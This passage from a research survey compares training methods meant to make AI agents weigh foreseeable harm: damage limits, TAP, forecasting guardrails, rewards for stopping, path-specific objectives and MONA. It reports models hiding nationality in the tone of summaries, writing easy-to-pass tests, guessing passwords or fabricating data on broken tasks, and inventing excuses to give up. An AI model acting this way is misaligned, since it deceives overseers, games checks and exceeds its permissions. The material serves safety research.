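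Anthropic's late replays come closest, because a model in the middle of an attack has had more time to expect the harm than one that hasn't started. But it has also done more work on the plan, and its context contains more of its own arguments for continuing.

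## Training designs that keep expected harm at full weight

Better forecasts might stop an agent that doesn't think about harm until it is halfway through a task, but they won't stop one that foresees the harm and gives it little weight. Designers have to change that weight, either directly, with a limit or penalty on damage, or indirectly, through the tasks the agent trains on. Some designers instead have the agent ignore part of what it foresees, so that it has no reason to manipulate anyone.

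### Limits on average damage

Putting a price on damage is hard, so designers often set a limit instead. The agent maximises its average pay, subject to

E[damage] ≤ d

where E means the average over trips and d is the limit. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same approach for language models, with helpfulness in place of pay and harmfulness in place of damage. The training program usually turns the limit into a price, λ, and works with a formula called the Lagrangian:

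E[pay] − λ × (E[damage] − d)

The agent adjusts its policy to maximize this. Meanwhile, the program raises λ when average damage is above the limit and lowers it when average damage is below the limit, but never below zero.

Suppose the delivery company limits average damage to 1 per trip. If the agent takes the shortcut with probability p, its average pay is 7 + 3p and its average damage is 4p. It can therefore take the shortcut on at most a quarter of its trips, which earns it an average of 7.75. Each extra unit of permitted damage would let it earn another 0.75, so λ is 0.75. With this λ, the shortcut scores 10 − 4 × 0.75 = 7, the same as the long way.

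The penalty rate weights damage just as *w* does, so the limit in effect sets *w* to 0.75. An agent at full weight would never take the shortcut, but this one does damage of 100 in every 100 trips and has no reason to stop. If it went the long way every time, its damage would be under the limit, the program would lower the penalty rate, and the shortcut would become attractive again. With a limit of 4, the penalty rate would fall to zero and the agent would always take the shortcut.

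Each unit of damage gets less weight when the harm is more serious. If each crossing did damage of 40, the limit would allow 1 crossing in 40 trips, and λ would be 0.075. Average damage would still be 1 per trip, but the agent would sometimes do damage of 40 for 3 extra units of reward.

The company could avoid this by subtracting the full damage from the reward and keeping the limit as a backstop. The agent would then always go the long way and earn 7 instead of 7.75. But the company would have to measure pay and damage on the same scale, which is what the limit was meant to avoid.

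Delay also weakens a limit. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) applies the limit to a discounted total of future costs. With a discount of 10% per step, damage of 4 that arrives three steps later counts as 2.9, so a limit of 1 would allow the shortcut on 34% of trips.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that the Lagrangian doesn't guarantee a policy that is both safe and as good as the limit allows. For example, when damage has a weight of 0.75 per unit, the delivery agent's two routes score the same, so its score gives it no reason to keep the shortcut to a quarter of its trips. The paper instead proposes a fixed penalty for each unit of average damage above the limit. If that penalty is more than 0.75, the agent scores highest by taking the shortcut on exactly a quarter of its trips. This makes the limit firmer, but damage below it still doesn't lower the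 agent's score.

A limit on average damage also guarantees little about any single trip, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out. If a bridge collapsed on 1 crossing in 100 and each collapse did damage of 100, an agent could cross it on every trip and still meet a limit of 1. Training with a limit is still much better than training without one. In Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, ordinary reinforcement learning earned high rewards but broke the safety limits, while Lagrangian methods kept to them fairly consistently.

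### Rare and severe harms

Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TAP*, studied agents whose usual way of working is occasionally disastrous. Their SafeTask benchmark has 1,295 tasks from 64 areas of business, all with harmless requests. In about 12% of runs, a hidden hazard makes the direct approach likely to cause irreversible damage. An agent can check for the hazard first, but this slightly reduces its reward. They also adapted CAPE-Bench, whose tasks come in pairs that differ only in a hidden fact.

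The table shows how often two of their models did harm when the hazard was present.

| Training | Qwen3-8B, SafeTask | Qwen3-8B, CAPE-Bench | OLMo-3-7B, SafeTask | OLMo-3-7B, CAPE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 91.6% | 31.2% | 84.8% | 34.4% |
| GRPO | 99.7% | 86.3% | 99.3% | 86.1% |
| GRPO with a Lagrangian | 99.1% | 91.4% | 97.2% | 71.5% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 0.0% | 81.6% | 27.9% |

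GRPO made the agents less careful, and multiplying the penalties by 4 or 8 didn't solve the problem. Both happened because GRPO divides advantages by the spread of rewards in each group. Suppose two of eight delivery trips go the long way and earn 7, while six cross the weak bridge and earn 10. If the bridge holds, the advantages of the six crossings add up to +3.5. If it collapses under one of them, that trip earns −90 and the six advantages add up to −0.6. Multiplying the −90 by 8 only changes this to −0.7, and makes no difference in groups where the bridge holds.

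TAP replaces the average with a measure that concentrates on the worst runs. It calculates how many standard deviations each reward is above the group average, zᵢ, and gives each run a weight:

weightᵢ = exp(−2zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−2zⱼ)

The run's advantage is 1 minus the product of its weight and the group size. In the group with one collapse, the six crossings' advantages now add up to −2.0. But in a group where the bridge holds, the two careful trips are the worst, so TAP penalizes them more than GRPO does, and the crossings' total rises from +3.5 under GRPO to +5.8 under TAP. Dong and colleagues had the hazard appear in 40% of training runs, then reweighted the runs to match its real frequency. This probably kept groups without an accident from dominating.

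On SafeTask, agents completed at most about five percentage points fewer hazard-free tasks after TAP than after GRPO. They were still far from safe, since Qwen3-8B caused harm in two-thirds of the runs with a hazard.

Acting directly had the higher average reward in these benchmarks even after penalties, so an agent with a *w* of 1 would also have acted directly. TAP helps by weighting rare disasters more heavily than an average would. It doesn't help with routine damage, because if all eight trips flatten the flowers, they all get the same weight and every advantage is zero.

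### Learning rules for routine damage

Three changes to the learning rule would stop routine damage from losing weight as the agent gets used to it.

One design uses a baseline that ignores the agent's action, so that expected damage can't cancel itself out. This sacrifices almost no noise reduction, since action-dependent baselines reduced noise no further in tests. But when all the trips in a group take the shortcut, the agent also needs a trip that goes the long way for comparison. The company could send one trip in eight that way, which would give up 3 units of pay and prevent 4 units of damage. The program would have to account for the agent not having chosen that route.

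Another design keeps the default fixed at intact flower beds, however often the agent has crossed them. The drawback is that if the owner replaces the flower beds with a driveway, the agent will keep avoiding it until somebody updates the default. A person should make that decision. If the default changed automatically with the agent's behavior, it could shift as NASA's standard for O-rings did.

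The remaining change is to keep costly events in memory however predictable they are. A program that favours surprises could set the priority of a stored step to

|prediction error| + 0.25 × damage + ε

A fully predicted crossing would then have a priority of about 1, so the agent would rehearse it about as often as a step with an error of 1, rather than one-sixteenth as often. The program could also reserve part of the memory for harmful events, so that they stay there after the agent has learned to avoid them. Both measures use memory and training time, and the program still has to correct for the bias from uneven rehearsal.

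Rehearsal alone may not be enough, because the repeated falls in the hill game that Lipton and colleagues studied stopped only with a separate danger predictor. The support for the baseline and the fixed default is mainly mathematical. None of these changes helps if the reward omits the damage.

### Forecasting before acting

A better forecast changes the delivery agent's route only if the agent's *w* is high enough. Suppose the agent expects damage of 2 and then learns that the true figure is 4. At full weight, the shortcut's score falls from 8 to 6 and the agent goes the long way. If *w* is 0.5, the score falls from 9 to 8 and the agent still takes the shortcut.

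Training can improve forecasts. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a language model to predict how computer environments respond to actions. The predictions it made in its reasoning before acting went from 69.9% to 78.3% correct, and it did better at its tasks. These gains are not evidence of safer conduct, since an agent can use better forecasts to pursue any goal.

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SafePred*, used forecasts specifically to prevent harm. Before an agent acts, a second language model predicts the immediate and long-term consequences and checks them against a safety policy. If every option looks too risky, the agent must revise its plan. In one example, an agent setting up a project might upgrade the computer's main copy of Python, which looks harmless but breaks other programs that depend on the old version. Chen and colleagues report safety scores above 97.6% on two benchmarks.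 Many of the tests involved attackers planting malicious instructions, so the scores are weaker evidence about damage from an agent's ordinary work.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested whether the forecasts themselves make agents safer. They gave agents no forecasts, forecasts they could choose to consult, or forecasts that could block an action. They then replaced the blocking forecasts with irrelevant text, inverted them, or ran each action in a copy of the environment to see what it would do. These are the scores out of 100 for Qwen3.5-27B on office-style computer tasks.

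| Feedback before acting | Safety | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Optional forecasts | 73.4 | 84.4 |
| Blocking forecasts | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Inverted forecasts | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Results from a copy | 84.7 | 78.3 |

The agent was safer with irrelevant text than with real forecasts, and results from a copy did no better than a language model's guess. Much of the improvement therefore probably comes from interrupting the agent, which makes it reconsider or do less, leaving it fewer chances to break a rule.

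When forecasts were optional, agents consulted them in 25% to 47% of these runs, depending on the model. They usually changed their action afterwards, but at most a fifth of the changes made the action safer. Blocking forecasts improved safety for all four models on computer tasks, but not consistently on simulated household tasks. The share of household runs that Zhao and colleagues could confirm as both successful and safe rose from 20.4% to 33.0% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and fell from 27.5% to 26.0% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

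Blocking forecasts also used 6.3 times as much text as no forecasts on computer tasks, and 3.2 times as much on household tasks. The forecasts got worse further ahead. Several models caught far fewer risks beyond the next action, even when their overall accuracy stayed fairly steady. Accuracy can stay steady because most actions are safe, so a model can be right about those while missing the dangerous ones.

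Forecasts may still be useful despite these results. Mythos 5 attacked much less often when Anthropic added a thought about harm to its reasoning early in the task. The timing may matter, or a model may act on its own conclusions more readily than on a report from a tool. A designer who uses a separate forecaster should run it in a fresh conversation, since models tend to judge actions more leniently when they see them as their own. If the forecaster's warnings go to a person, varying how the warnings look would help the person keep noticing them.

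### Letting predicted harm shape training

Forecasts can also change what an agent learns, so that it needs less supervision when it acts. *SafeDojo* (2026) trained robot arms this way. A video model predicts what will happen if the robot makes a series of movements. One network assesses whether the task succeeds, and another predicts the probability of hitting an obstacle at each step. The robot tries 16 simulated sequences at a time, and training favours those with high success and low predicted collision risk.

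The program keeps the predicted cost near a limit with the same kind of adjustable price as in the delivery example:

new price = max(0, old price + 0.05 × (average predicted cost − 0.2))

When obstacles were near the target object, the robots completed the task without a collision 8.25 percentage points more often than with the best alternative. When the obstacles were in positions the robots hadn't seen in training, the method did only about as well as its strongest competitor that didn't use imagined videos. The networks learned about collisions from 750 simulated examples per group of tasks, so no real robot had to crash. But the limit applies to predicted collisions rather than real ones. If the delivery company's predictor predicted damage of 2 instead of 4, a limit of 1 would allow the shortcut on half of all trips.

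*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) uses predicted harm to adjust the choices of an already trained agent, which reduced the agent's ethical violations in text adventure games. A standard method instead subtracts a penalty for predicted harm from the value of each action during training. Adjusting choices after training lets a designer change the weight on harm without retraining the agent, but the agent's own values stay the same, so its conduct depends on the adjustment remaining in place.

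Rathva, Srivastava and Mishra (2025), in *Embedded Safety-Aligned Intelligence via Differentiable Internal Alignment Embeddings*, propose building a forecast of harm into the agent. Each agent would maintain a list of numbers whose size represents the harm it predicts. Before acting, it would forecast this list for every available action, and training would penalise it when its list differed from the one that a policy favouring the least harmful actions would produce. The proposal is purely theoretical. It requires someone to supply a correct measure of harm and assumes that the size of the list keeps tracking that measure. Otherwise, the agent could reduce its penalty by making its forecasts smaller while doing as much harm as before.

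### Teaching language models to stop

An agent under pressure to finish a task can cause harm when no harmless way to finish exists. Anthropic tried to train for this by making ordinary tasks impossible for a legitimate reason. The model earns a reward only if it accepts failure and doesn't try to get around the obstacle. In the delivery example, an equivalent design would close the long way, set the damage on the shortcut to 40, and reward the agent for bringing the parcel back.

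Anthropic had early versions of these environments when it trained Mythos 5, but released a model trained without them. It had weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and its employees found the version without them much more usable. That version had also learned to ask fewer unnecessary questions, so the environments may not explain the difference in usability. Anthropic now thinks leaving them out was a mistake and doubts that they did much to make the model lazy.

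Anthropic measured the effect of alignment environments by taking a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continuing with a wider set of them. It then tested for biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios outside the training set, such as one that tempted the model to publish a malicious package. A language model scored the bias from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. The midway copy averaged 5.2, the released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1, and the copy trained with more alignment environments averaged 2.8.

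This is good evidence that training can reduce a failure that contributed to a real attack. About half of the improvement from 5.2 to 2.8 might have happened anyway, since the released model improved too. This is also a single comparison, and two training runs can differ by chance. Biased reasoning mainly affects the forecast, so a model could lose the bias and still have a low *w*. But the environments also reward the model for giving up results it could get by causing harm, which might raise *w*.

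Rewarding a model for stopping might teach it to invent excuses to give up more often. When Anthropic looked for milder biased reasoning in Mythos 5's training, 18.6% of the episodes it flagged involved such excuses. Training should therefore mix impossible tasks with difficult ones that the model can finish. Designers also need to find tasks that are impossible by accident. In some computer tasks where a flaw had removed the intended solution, Mythos 5 guessed large numbers of passwords or made up data, and justified this by saying that the environment was simulated.

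In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) trained four open models for safety and helpfulness in different orders. Most of the 144 tasks were legitimate requests, such as one to raise a patient's medication dose that didn't specify by how much. Separate language models simulated the tools and scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Plaut trained the four models on pairs of attempts at the same task to prefer the safer one, the more helpful one, or the one with the higher average score.

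The developers had already given all four models safety training, but the models scored poorly and tended to act at the first opportunity. Plaut's safety training made them much safer, and 84% of the gain remained after further training for helpfulness alone. By contrast, Dong and colleagues found that training for task rewards made agents more dangerous. One likely reason for the difference is that Plaut's method kept each model close to its safety-trained version. Dong and colleagues also rewarded speed, which gave agents a direct reason to skip checks.

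Across all the combinations, safer models were less helpful, and a straight line explained 77% of the variation. Training for both safety and helpfulness at once produced a model that fell on the same line. The training data included attempts that scored well on both, often by looking up information and offering the user a choice before acting, but models evidently don't learn this strategy just because the data contains it. TAP came closer to achieving both, perhaps because a quick check was usually enough in its benchmarks to let the agent finish safely.

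Li and colleagues' clinical trial and journal scenarios put rules and targets in much sharper conflict. But the team tested finished models and warns that its results can't show which training made some models safer than others. Researchers could find out by running the same scenarios on copies of one model trained in different ways.

### Leaving out effects on people

An agent with full weight on harm may still have a reason to manipulate people, for instance by persuading the gardener that flattened flowers are fashionable. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, remove that reason. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for, such as somebody's political beliefs. When the agent evaluates an action, it calculates the reward as if the delicate part were in the state it would have been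 in under a default action:

E[reward from the action, with the delicate part as under the default]

In one example from Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is standing on the short path. The long path earns 1, and the short path earns 10 only if the person is out of the way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The agent they propose calculates as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, it does take the short path, because it can respond to changes in the delicate part, here the person's position, without having a reason to cause them.

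The same calculation can hide damage. If the designer marks the flower beds as delicate, the delivery agent evaluates the shortcut as if the beds were still intact. The shortcut scores 10, the long way scores 7, and *w* is 0. The method prevents an agent from using something as a means to an end, but the flowers are just in the delivery agent's way, and it gains nothing from flattening them.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt acknowledge this limit. Their agents can still cause side effects, so the method is safe only if the delicate part is also stable. Stable here means that an agent that isn't trying to change the delicate part is unlikely to do harm. They think this is plausible for political beliefs, which many people already try to influence, but they consider proving it an open problem.

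Their own experiment, a simulated recommendation service in which users came to like whatever topics they saw, shows what can happen without stability. The method slowed changes in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, but even random recommendations changed them somewhat. A designer should therefore leave the flower beds in the ordinary reward and mark only the gardener's opinions as delicate. Even then, the score would leave out any distress the agent caused the gardener.

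### Leaving out later consequences

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, leave out what happens later rather than one part of the world. Ordinary training credits an action with all the rewards that follow it, so an agent can learn a plan whose early steps make sense only because of a later trick. MONA instead scores each action by

immediate reward + overseer's approval

where approval is a judgement, made in advance, of how useful the action will be. The agent can still make long-term plans, but only training on the overseer's foresight encourages them.

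In one experiment, a language model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided each case from its own summary. In the data, nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the summary's tone, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. With MONA, it didn't learn to do this.

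In another experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were easy to pass, while training with MONA led it to write programs that did better on independent tests.

The overseer must not base approval on what actually happened. When Farquhar, Varma and colleagues calculated approval by letting a fixed copy of the loan model finish the task and scoring the result, the hidden signals came back.

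Under this rule, an agent underweights delayed damage if the overseer underestimates it. Suppose the damage of 4 appears three steps after the delivery. An ordinary agent would eventually learn about it from its rewards, but a MONA agent learns only what the overseer predicted. If the overseer expects damage of 2, the shortcut scores 8, so the agent takes it, and its effective *w* is 0.5. More experience won't correct this unless the overseer's predictions improve.

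Farquhar, Varma and colleagues accept that MONA gives up some performance. They argue that an overseer who can't understand a plan also can't tell whether it is brilliant or harmful, so not rewarding such plans in training is safer. Overseers could improve their foresight by hiring researchers or using prediction markets, although traders might bet on a plan's high score without noticing that the plan cheats. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems because they consider monitoring a better first step. For harms that take only one action, they suggest dividing tasks into steps small enough to evaluate.

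MONA works well against elaborate schemes, which earn no reward unless the overseer sees their value. It works less well against a careless shortcut that is rewarded immediately, because an overseer who fails to foresee the damage will still approve of the shortcut.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a predictor that can forecast the consequences of its own outputs, but whose training never rewards it for causing any particular result. If people later observe the consequences, they can add them as ordinary facts to the data for the next training run. An overseer with such a predictor could learn about slow damage after the fact and take it into account in future approvals.

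### The designs compared

| Design | Failure it addresses | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on average damage | Harm has no price | Fewer violations in simulated robot tasks | Permits steady harm up to the limit |
| TAP | Averages hide rare disasters | Less harm than before training | Slightly fewer completed tasks |
| Action-independent baseline and fixed default | Routine damage stops counting | Mainly mathematical | Somebody must update the default |
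| Protected memory of costly events | The agent forgets harms it avoids | A danger predictor stopped repeated falls | Memory and training time |
| Blocking forecasts | The agent overlooks harm | Mixed, with gains even from irrelevant text | 3 to 6 times as much text |
| Predicted harm in training | Learning from real accidents | 8.25 points more safe successes for robot arms | Repeats the predictor's mistakes |
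| Rewards for stopping | Biased reasoning under pressure | Average bias of 2.8 instead of 4.1 | May encourage giving up |
| Path-specific objectives | Manipulating people | Slower change in simulated preferences | Hides side effects on the delicate part |
| MONA | Tricks that take several steps | No hidden signals in loan decisions | Hides delayed harm the overseer misses |
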